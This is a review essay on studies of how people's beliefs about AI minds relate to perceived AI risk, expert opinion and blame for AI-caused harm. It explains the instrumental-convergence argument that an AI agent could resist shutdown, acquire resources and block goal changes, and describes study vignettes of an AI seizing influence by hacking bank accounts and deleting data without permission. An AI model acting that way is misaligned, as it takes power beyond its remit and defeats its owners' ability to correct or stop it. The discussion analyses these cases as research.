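Guingrich and Graziano's other results are more relevant to calibration. People who were lonelier or more neurotic took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, and people who were more agreeable or more comfortable with technology took a more favourable one. A person's loneliness doesn't change how dangerous AI is, so some of the variation in people's estimates is unrelated to the actual risk, whatever that risk is. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of beliefs about machine minds from the effects of these personal differences.

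### Seeing a mind and feeling safe

*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the AIMS supplement (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), reports that participants who attributed more mind to language models trusted AI more, felt more positively about it, and saw it as less of a threat. If denying machines a mind made people complacent, these participants should have been more afraid of AI.

Mind here means the average rating of 14 capacities. A factor analysis sorted most of them into three groups:

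| Factor | Main capacities | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-relational | Thinking analytically, being rational, controlling themselves, situational awareness, understanding human values, upholding human values, maintaining human-safe goals, being friendly with humans | 39% |
| Self-direction | Seeking power, having their own motivations, deciding their own goals | 22% |
| Affective-experiential | Having feelings, experiencing emotions | 12% |

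The remaining capacity, self-awareness, fell almost equally between the first two groups. Self-direction is close to perceived autonomy but also includes seeking power. People who thought that language models decide their own goals also tended to think that these models seek power, a connection many AI safety researchers make too.

The overall index of mind perception is an awkward measure for studying risk because it includes friendliness and keeping human-safe goals. A person who rates a language model highly on these has more or less said that it is safe, so it would be odd for her to call AI a serious threat. Part of the link between seeing a mind and feeling safe is therefore built into the questions. If someone raises her ratings for friendliness, human-safe goals, and understanding and upholding human values by 40 points each, her mind perception score rises by about 11 points, even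 if she has not changed her view of whether the machine thinks, feels or wants anything.

The index can even rank people in the wrong order. For example, a contented user might give language models 70 out of 100 for self-awareness and everything in the first row of the table, and 10 for everything else, for an average of 49. A worried neighbour might give 30 where she gave 70, 80 for each kind of self-direction, and 10 for feelings. His average is 38, so he counts as seeing less mind in AI, although he thinks it wants power and she doesn't. Pauketat and colleagues left the question of how self-direction itself relates to fear for future research, which could use their public data.

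A general liking for AI might also account for part of the correlation. Someone who likes AI may answer every question about it favourably, including questions about its rationality and its effect on future generations. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to measure a more specific tendency to overrate AI's benefits by neglecting its dangers. Among 543 participants, the new measure overlapped strongly with single questions about how positive or negative they felt towards AI. It seems hard to ask people about the dangers of AI without also measuring how much they like it.

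Using AI could also lead people to see a mind in it and to feel comfortable with it. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), most people who did not use companion chatbots said that a chatbot with emotions would make them very uncomfortable, whereas regular users tended to like the idea. Dreksler and colleagues found that members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to think that an AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than one without. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the influence may instead run the other way, with fear making people reluctant to attribute a mind to AI at all.

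### Telling people that an AI is autonomous

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving people different descriptions of the same machine. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up.

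In the first experiment, some people read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion turned itself on, dropped its goal of doing calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The second experiment varied sentience, which corresponds to perceived experience. People read that Corion either took intense pleasure in the breeze or felt nothing. The last two experiments combined the descriptions, making Corion autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

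The researchers then asked participants whether AI in general may be harmful, using the same three statements as the AIMS supplement, and whether they supported bans on certain kinds of advanced AI. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
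|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Up 0.28 | No reliable effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | Up 0.32 | Up 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Up about 0.24 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | Down about 0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Up about 0.11 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm slightly in all three experiments. In the first, the rise was about half a point on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen participant who read about the autonomous Corion would be more worried than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 58% of the time. In the largest experiment, that figure was about 53%, and the description explained only 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. The average difference across the three experiments, weighted by sample size, was about 0.16 standard deviations.

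The statistical evidence for this effect was clearest in the third experiment. The effect was only just significant in the largest experiment, even though its size gave it the best chance of detecting the effect.

These numbers may understate how much beliefs about autonomy matter. Average ratings of Corion's autonomy were 75 out of 100 in one group of the first experiment and 12 in the other, so the descriptions did change how autonomous it seemed. But the questions about harm concerned AI in general, and one imaginary assistant gives people little reason to change their minds about all of AI. Corion also used its freedom harmlessly, to read about the weather. A story in which it copied itself onto other computers would probably have frightened people more, but then we wouldn't know whether they were reacting to the autonomy or to the copying.

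Autonomy may have had no detectable effect on support for bans because the three bans were on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and none would have stopped anyone from building an autonomous Corion. The effect might also have been too small to detect. In the largest experiment, perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.58. Even if that correlation arose entirely because perceived harm increases support, raising perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations would raise support by only about 0.06, which an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read about autonomous robots did become more willing to halt research on robots.

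The results for sentience may be inconsistent because some participants inferred autonomy from sentience and reacted to that. In the second experiment, people who read about the sentient Corion were told nothing about its autonomy, yet they rated it 37 points higher on autonomy than the other group did. In the later experiments, the descriptions stated whether Corion was autonomous, which left much less to infer, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this explanation. Pauketat and colleagues also mention that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI, which might explain why sentience lowered support for bans in that experiment.

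### How the survey and the experiments fit together

People who see more mind in AI fear it less, but people who read that an AI is autonomous fear AI slightly more. Both can be true because the findings involve different beliefs. Most of the capacities in the survey's index concern competence and good behaviour, and only three concern self-direction. The experiments changed beliefs about self-direction but kept Corion's job the same.

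The survey also compares people who differ in many ways at once. Someone who uses AI daily may think it is clever, friendly and somewhat self-directed, and worry little about it. If she learned that it had started choosing its own tasks, she might worry more, but still less than a neighbour who has never used it.

The quiz results looked similar, since a single score for human-likeness would have hidden their opposite relationships with intelligence and feelings. For risk, perceived autonomy seems to be the belief that matters most. People who think AI can't act on its own are a little less afraid than they would otherwise be. Whether this makes them worse calibrated depends on whether they are right about autonomy and whether autonomy is what makes AI dangerous.

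### From perceived risk to regulation

Beliefs that change how much people fear AI could also change what they want governments to do about it. Bullock and colleagues used the AIMS supplement to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some of it, including the development of AI smarter than humans. Perceived risk was the best predictor. Among people with similar trust and backgrounds, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans.

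People who trusted AI technologies were less supportive of both a slowdown and bans, while people who trusted the government were more supportive of both. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown, but trust in companies was not reliably related to support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. This makes sense, because people want regulation only if they think there is something to regulate and expect the regulator to do it well. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a ban because one of them doesn't trust governments to enforce it.

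Bullock and colleagues did not include mind perception in these analyses. Combining their results with the others does not establish that people who see a mind in AI trust it more, fear it less and therefore oppose regulation. Each of those links is a correlation from a single questionnaire, and a general liking for AI could produce all of them. The experiments could have shown a causal chain, but they found only a small effect at its first step.

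### Experts who expect tools and experts who expect agents

Experts also disagree about machine goals. Field surveyed 111 people with a graduate-level background or professional experience in machine learning, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

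Many of the experts did not know the argument from instrumental convergence, which bears directly on this disagreement. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. For example, an AI agent that keeps a warehouse stocked can't order anything after someone has switched it off, so staying on helps it do the job. More money and computing power would also help, as would preventing anyone from giving it a different job. The same things would be useful to an agent that designs bridges or sells insurance. If the agent can work this out and has the means to act on it, an ordinary task gives it a reason to resist its owners, even though nobody gave it that aim and it feels no fear of being switched off.

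The argument requires only functional goals, so it is a direct reply to the claim that a machine without real desires can't turn against anyone. But it assumes that the system plans ahead and understands its own situation, and that resisting would work better than cooperating. An agent that expected its owners to notice and shut it down might do better to cooperate. The argument therefore identifies a pressure on such systems to resist, but not how strong that pressure will be in any particular one.

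Only 21% of Field's 111 experts (about 23 people) knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of these, 29% (about seven people) agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, compared with 41% of the others. With so few people, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Two other results are more reliable. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity with "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, was also associated with a difference in views. Only 15% of experts familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

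Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments about AI risk. Equally, people who were already worried may have sought out those arguments and learned the vocabulary from them, while people who thought the subject silly never read about it. About one in ten participants worked in AI safety, where people learn these terms as part of the job, and they were by far the least likely to say that people overstate the risks. Because so few participants were familiar with instrumental convergence, this small group could account for much of the difference.

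51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, far more than knew the term. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more strongly than the other experts, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale compared with 3.4. Many experts therefore accept something like the argument's conclusion without knowing the term, and learning it might not change their minds much.

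Field tried to test the effect of arguments by having participants read one of four passages. Three warned about the risks of powerful technology, mostly AI, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages were not reliable. This is only weak evidence that arguments have little effect, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for learning a subject, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage.

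People who know more about AI in other respects tend to be less worried. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that, in a German sample, people with higher AI literacy thought ChatGPT less dangerous. Field's more concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts. So people who know how to build the systems tend to worry less than people who know the arguments about what could go wrong, but neither kind of knowledge guarantees good calibration. An engineer may know that today's model has no lasting goals and still be no better than anyone else at judging what its successors will do.

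### Whether the fear itself comes from fiction

Thinking of AI as only a machine may make people too relaxed about its risks, but sceptics argue that people fear AI because they imagine it as a resentful human. The sceptics have some historical support. The word "robot" comes from a play in which robots rebel against humanity, and films have been retelling the story since. When Field asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies. Another thought that people should worry less about evil AI and more about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

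If the sceptics are right about where the fear comes from, their criticism is serious. People raised on stories about murderous robots would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear would not be evidence about the danger. I have made the same criticism of people who are calm because they think machines can't want anything, and it would be unfair to accept it in only one case.

There is little evidence that fiction causes the fear, though. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. They suggest that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* may influence people's attitudes, but they didn't test this. In the AIMS supplement, people who agreed that reality matches science fiction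 saw slightly more risk in AI, but their agreement was more strongly associated with trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Science fiction fans also trusted AI more.

Anthropomorphism doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In the supplement, the people who attributed the most mind to AI were less afraid of it, but they should have been the most afraid if people feared AI because they saw it as human. The experiments give the sceptics more support, because people became more worried about AI when they read that it acted on its own. However, acting independently isn't unique to humans, and people can fear a runaway lorry without attributing a mind to it.

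Films may also make people less worried than they should be. Field suggests that some experts dismiss AI risk because the public version of it is cartoonish, while fewer people discuss the technical arguments. Someone who has learned from films that dangerous machines are hateful will look for hatred and be reassured by a polite chatbot, but a machine can be dangerous without hatred, like the warehouse agent in the example above.

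A better sceptical reply than the one about films accepts that instrumental convergence requires no feelings, but objects that it still assumes something human-like, a single agent that keeps one goal and plans for it over a long time. Several of Field's experts doubted that present methods will ever produce such an agent, and one called current language models "non-agential". This moves the dispute from why people are afraid to how AI systems work, where evidence can settle more of it. Researchers can measure how long a system keeps to a goal and what it does when someone gets in the way.

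The Corion experiments are a rough test of whether people fear AI mainly because they imagine that it has feelings. If so, reading that a machine feels nothing should calm them. In the two largest experiments, reading this made no reliable difference to how harmful people thought AI might be. Reading that the machine never acts independently did calm them a little, which is reasonable if the danger lies in losing control of a machine rather than in its feelings.

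## Beliefs about machine minds and blame for harm

Causing harm, deserving blame for it and being liable for it are different, and they don't always fall on the same party. If a dog runs out through an open gate and a passing cyclist swerves and breaks her arm, the dog caused the accident, but its owner is to blame if he left the gate open. He may also have to pay for the injury, in some places even if he was careful. When an AI system causes harm, people's beliefs about its mind may affect whom they blame and how much.

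### What makes blame misassigned

In 2014 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed a path model of how people arrive at blame. People first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on the person's reasons. If it wasn't, blame depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to. For example, if a dog gets out through an open gate and causes an accident, its owner didn't intend the harm, but he should have shut the gate and could easily have done so.

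Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this model on 199 Americans who acted as jurors in invented cases about AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligations and abilities, and divided the fault between the parties. When two parties had caused the harm unintentionally, 84% of the time jurors gave at least as much of the fault to the one that, by their own answers, had more of an obligation or ability to prevent it. Shuffling each juror's fault shares at random would have produced 58%. The model was worse at predicting how much fault each party got. Parties that received identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% under random shuffling.

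Someone therefore assigns blame wrongly if they get one of these facts wrong, for example by assuming that a driver had time to brake when she didn't. If two jurors agree on the facts but divide the fault differently, their disagreement is moral, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

Liability for negligence in the United States generally requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury in a way the law recognises. An AI system can't be a defendant under current US tort law because it is not a legal person. It can't bear fault or pay compensation, so a court has to trace the harm to a human or a company.

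Someone can have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. An employer generally has to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The European Union will apply this rule to AI products released from December 9, 2026.

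### Whether anyone is to blame

According to *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI that supports human decisions, holding someone accountable is usually fair only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued in the 2000s that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody meets such conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

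Suppose a farm robot chooses a fertiliser that poisons a village's water. The owner didn't intend this, couldn't have foreseen it and couldn't control the robot once it was at work, and the same may be true of the programmers. The robot made the choice, but most philosophers think blaming a robot makes little sense. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compare the robot to a traffic jam, which can make someone late but isn't an appropriate target for moral blame. If all this is right, no way of assigning the blame is fully correct.

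Other philosophers doubt that such gaps exist. Alex Leveringhaus argues that people who use an AI system are responsible for what it causes if they knowingly took a risk. On this view, the farmer is to blame if he knew the robot might do something unpredictable, even though he couldn't have known what. But nearly every useful machine carries some risk, so we would still need to know which risks a reasonable farmer would take.

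The dispute affects how we should judge ordinary people's beliefs. Those who worry about people blaming machines often assume that some human deserves the blame instead. If responsibility gaps are real, blaming the farmer is sometimes a mistake too. The law can still make him compensate the villagers without finding that he deserves blame.

### Seeing a mind and blaming the machine

Ordinary people are more willing to blame machines than philosophers expected. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for violating a moral norm.

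What a machine is called can affect how much agency people attribute to it and how much they blame it for harm. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had 145 people read about accidents, including one at a car factory where a metal rod impaled a worker's shoulder. Some participants read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" had been moving the rod, and others read that a "fabrication machine" had. The stories were otherwise the same. On seven-point scales, people attributed 0.27 points more agency to the robots and blamed them 0.29 points more.

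A second experiment, with 143 people, had similar results. It also measured perceived experience, meaning how much people thought the robots and machines could feel. Ratings were close to zero for both, although people blamed the robots slightly more.

These effects are small, but describing the machine more fully has a larger effect. Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed military robot that opened fire during a raid, after which a girl died of her wounds. When the description gave the robot better sensors and more independence, people rated its agency about 1.1 points higher and blamed it about 0.6 points more.

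In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart tested which abilities lead people to blame a machine. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that managed potato fields and used a new fertiliser despite a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest Jarvis had the concepts of a potato and a dollar, but not of pollution or human health. A more capable Jarvis had those concepts too, and could work out what people were thinking. Participants were much more likely to say that the capable Jarvis knew of the risk, and they blamed it substantially more. Adding something like emotions made no measurable difference.

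This is roughly what the path model would predict, since people can't reasonably expect a robot to protect human health if it has no concept of it. Perceived agency may also affect which features of an action people focus on. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) analysed answers from 625 people who read nine stories about Alice, who was either a human or a machine. In one story, Alice swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was.

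The researchers put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how strongly perceived wrongness depended on perceived harm and intention. For a moderately intentional action, each extra 0.1 of harm added about 0.04 to the perceived wrongness of a machine's action and 0.03 to that of a human's. For a moderately harmful action, each extra 0.1 of intention added about 0.03 for a machine and 0.05 for a human. People thus gave harm more weight and intention less when judging machines than when judging humans. Describing the machine as able to plan moved judgments of it towards the human pattern, but describing it as able to feel did not.

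One study found a larger role for perceived feelings. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. Participants assigned the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility for each additional point of mind they attributed to it on a seven-point scale. Ratings of its emotions and personality predicted its share of the responsibility better than ratings of its agency. But this was a correlation, and people who think a photo app has emotions may be unusual in other ways. Experiments by Kneer and Stuart and by Zhang and colleagues varied the machine's apparent feelings and found little effect on how people judged it.

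### Whether people mean that the robot knew

When participants say that Jarvis knew about the risk, they may be speaking loosely, as people do about thermostats. Stuart and Kneer tested this with 513 people and a similar story about fertiliser. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser polluted the groundwater.

People attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. On average, they doubted that any of the three wanted to pollute the water, and they doubted it to a similar degree for each. They judged the action equally wrong whoever did it, but generally blamed the robot somewhat less.

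Participants then saw four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Someone who had been speaking loosely about the robot could now reject the first statement and accept a more cautious one. But preferences among the four did not differ measurably between the robot, the human and the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

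This is good evidence that people don't use "know" metaphorically when they talk about robots, but it doesn't show that they think robots have minds like ours. Participants read in the story that Jarvis knew, so those who agreed may have just been reporting what they read. They may also think that anything that stores information and acts on it literally knows things, whether or not it is conscious. That would explain how people can say that a particular robot knew about a risk while most of Thellman and colleagues' participants denied that today's robots have genuine thoughts and intentions.

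In half of the stories, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Unexpectedly, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the robot more in those stories than in the ones where many people fell ill. Perhaps serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. However, the difference was only just significant when the robot knew of the danger, and not significant when it didn't. In Kneer and Stuart's other farm experiment, the outcome had no reliable effect on blame for the robot.

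### Whether humans get less of the blame

A company could use its AI as a scapegoat if blaming the machine led people to blame the responsible humans less. In Joo's survey, participants who attributed more mind to the AI assigned less responsibility to the company, by about three percentage points for each point of perceived mind. The shares assigned to the programmers and the government did not vary reliably with perceived mind.

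Joo then ran two experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that was described either without personal details or as a tall 30-year-old who liked coffee and had a dog. The personal details raised blame for the AI by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but did not reliably lower blame for anybody else. In the other, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as a fun-loving guitarist called Tony, its share of the responsibility rose by about a third of a standard deviation and the company's fell by about the same amount. These two differences were significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction and are easier to pass.

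The results differ partly because the studies used different response formats. In the survey and in the experiment with Tony, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility, so anything they added to the AI's share had to come from someone else's. In the experiment with the coffee drinker, participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

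Suppose a man rates his blame for a company at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and his blame for its AI at 2. If he has to divide 100% between them in proportion, the company gets 75%. He then learns that the AI could plan ahead, and his blame for it rises to 4. The company's share drops to 60%, although he still blames the company at 6. When the AI's share rises, the total for the other parties has to fall, but the format doesn't determine which of them loses. It is therefore still informative that the company's share fell in Joo's survey and the programmers' did not.

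The better format depends on whose judgments a study is about. Jurors who apportion fault in a lawsuit have to divide a fixed total, so a format that requires the same division is more informative about them. Separate ratings are better for studying public opinion, since people can be furious with a company and its chatbot at the same time.

Most other results from separate ratings show little scapegoating. In Dawtry and Callan's study, average ratings of the manager responsible for safety differed by only 0.03 points between accidents with robots and accidents with machines. Making the military robot more sophisticated did not reliably change how much people blamed its operator or the officer who ordered its use. In Kneer and Stuart's farm experiment, people tended to blame the company less when it used a more capable robot, but the difference fell just short of significance. People also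 had a good reason to be more lenient in that case, because letting a robot choose fertilisers is more careless if the robot has no concept of human health.

### Who chose the means

A more direct way to study perceived autonomy is to vary how much an AI decides for itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) did this with a story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the last, the AI decided by itself that it wanted more influence in society, that it needed money for this, and that it would hack the accounts to get it. About 160 people each read one version and rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100.

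| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted sharply towards the AI when it chose how to reach a goal, but almost no further when it also chose the goal. In the Corion experiments, people saw AI as somewhat more dangerous after reading about a machine that set its own goals. For blame, it seems enough that the machine worked out how to reach a goal someone gave it, as ordinary AI agents routinely do.

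The last row also shows that participants blamed a user who asked for neither money nor hacking about as much as one who had asked for money, which may be a mistake. They may have thought that anyone using such a system should monitor it, which would be a reasonable view about obligations. But if they thought the user could have foreseen or stopped the theft, the story gave them little reason to think so.

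Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Comparing the two sets of stories shows how much blame a human and an AI get for the same action:

| Action | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacking them on instructions | 87 | 47 |
| Telling the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
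| Deciding to hack them in order to make money | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 more points of blame than the AI in every case. The gap was widest for hacking on instructions, perhaps because people think only a human can refuse to obey. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains the difference, but they did not ask participants how autonomous they thought the AI was.

Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI to the story. In the version where the AI chose the means, the story now said that the developer had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the problem, and that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. They gave the user a significantly smaller causal role than people had when the story didn't mention a developer, even though he was now also at fault. The AI's causal role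 hardly changed. Adding another human thus seems to reduce the responsibility people assign to the other humans involved, but not to the AI.

Blame for the user also fell, from 50 to 28, when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user had done the same thing in both cases. Participants rated everyone separately, so the rating format can't have forced these changes. A company could apparently protect its customers from blame by describing its product as having more parts.

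These results are a problem for one version of the responsibility gap, some writers' fear that once an AI acts on its own, nobody will hold the people behind it responsible. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI a leading causal role and still held the developer responsible, at least when the story mentioned a developer and described what it had done wrong. News reports about AI accidents often omit these details.

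### Where the blame goes when the AI can't bear it

In court, jurors who blame an AI system have to assign that blame to another party, and Nguyen and colleagues studied which party they choose. Each mock juror considered two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer (the company that provided the AI system) and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

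Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed a basic check in both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of them. They blamed the AI most often in the leaked manuscript and deleted data cases, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately.

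Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user. In the manuscript case, for example, three jurors divided the fault the same way at first, but gave different answers once they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
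| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so there was no leakage. Juror B scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100%. This counts as leakage if the deployer should answer for everything the AI did wrong, but not if jurors should keep the other parties' shares in proportion. Juror C's answers count as leakage either way, since the deployer's share fell.

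Jurors blamed the AI in 97 of the records (each record is one juror's answers about one case). Blame leaked in 73% of these 97 records by the measure in which the deployer is expected to take on the AI's whole share, and in 27% by the measure that allows for scaling.

Which measure is more appropriate depends on what we think an AI system is. If it is like an employee, the company should answer for the AI's whole share of the fault, as it would for a careless clerk's, and the higher figure is the relevant one. If blaming the AI was a mistake, a juror might reasonably remove its share and keep the other shares in proportion, as American courts often do when a party can't pay. The lower figure is then fairer, but it may still be somewhat too high, because people rarely give exactly the same percentages twice and the study had no control group of jurors who divided the fault again without learning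 anything new.

Even a small shift of blame onto the victim can cost her a lot of money. If she lost $100,000 and the court reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% costs her $15,000. Under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so a juror who assigned 1% of the fault to a blameless victim could cost her the whole sum.

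Jurors' beliefs about machine minds barely predicted how much fault they assigned to the AI. Fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Neither correlation was reliably different from zero, and the data rule out correlations as high as 0.3.

Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors about the AI systems they used in daily life, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which a more capable machine attracted more blame. A juror who thinks her own chatbot can't plan may still think that the system in the story could, because she has just read that it deleted a company's files. The ratings were also limited, because two-thirds of the jurors gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about experience, and the two questions about agency did not measure it very consistently. The finding is therefore better evidence about general beliefs,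 such as "machines don't have minds", than about beliefs concerning one particular machine. People who say that AI is only a machine are usually expressing a general belief.

### Whether denying free will prevents misplaced blame

People who deny that machines have free will might be better at blaming the right people for harm. This would be true only if their denial stops them from blaming a machine for what its makers did, and if they then blame whoever deserves it.

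The first step has some support. People blamed robots less when they thought them less capable of planning and choosing, and they blamed the hacking AI least when it was following instructions. But even then they rated its blame at 47 out of 100, so people can blame a machine a good deal when it does only what its user tells it to do.

Calling a machine a tool doesn't prevent this either. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver at a junction with poor visibility. Her car had an AI assistant that could warn her of other traffic, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated their agreement with statements about responsibility from −100 to 100.

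In a study by Longin and colleagues, participants assigned a car's AI assistant 47 more points of responsibility for a crash if it had been active, and the driver 28 fewer. When the car avoided a crash, they assigned an active AI 137 more points and the driver 43 fewer. So people gave the AI far more credit for a good outcome than responsibility for a bad one. Yet they mostly described the assistant as a tool, and it made no difference whether it spoke or vibrated.

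Another 194 people read about a crash in a car with an ordinary warning device instead of an AI. They held the device no more responsible when it was active than when it was not. As with the AI, they held the driver less responsible when the device was active, by 17 points, so the evidence that AI is special is weaker for the driver. The main analysis did not count this drop as reliable, but the range Longin and colleagues give for it, from 6 to 29 points, doesn't include zero. People may judge a driver a little less harshly whenever she has any working device to rely on.

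Longin and colleagues did not ask whether the assistant had free will, but few people would attribute free will, in the ordinary sense, to something they regard as a tool. One of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors came close to describing the AI as a tool, writing that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, but still gave the AI 35% of the fault.

The bigger problem with the second step is that denying a machine autonomy can lead people to blame an innocent human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. The story didn't say which member was at fault. Participants held a human member more responsible when the other member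 was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100.

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI even when they imagined being that human, although people usually try to avoid blame. An experiment with 602 people suggested that they did so because they saw the AI as less autonomous. That experiment measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so something else about the AI could have produced the effect. Another experiment, with 601 people, tested whether mind perception explained the effect and found no support for this.

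The human did nothing in these stories to justify the extra blame. Part of the difference might be reasonable if a person who works with an AI has a duty to check its work, which she wouldn't have towards an equal colleague. But the stories gave both kinds of team the same task, and the bank that deployed a biased system might deserve more blame than anyone in the team.

People can also exaggerate how much control a human had. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if she could in theory have switched to manual control, even when she had no time to do so, as in a self-driving car crash. Under the path model, this is an error because she could not have prevented the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple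 zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

So denying that machines have free will may slightly reduce misplaced blame on machines, but it can increase misplaced blame on people. Its effect depends on whether a human was at fault. When a user tells an AI to hack bank accounts, it is right to look past the machine and blame the user. But the same habit can lead people to blame a loan officer who has done nothing wrong, because she is the nearest human.

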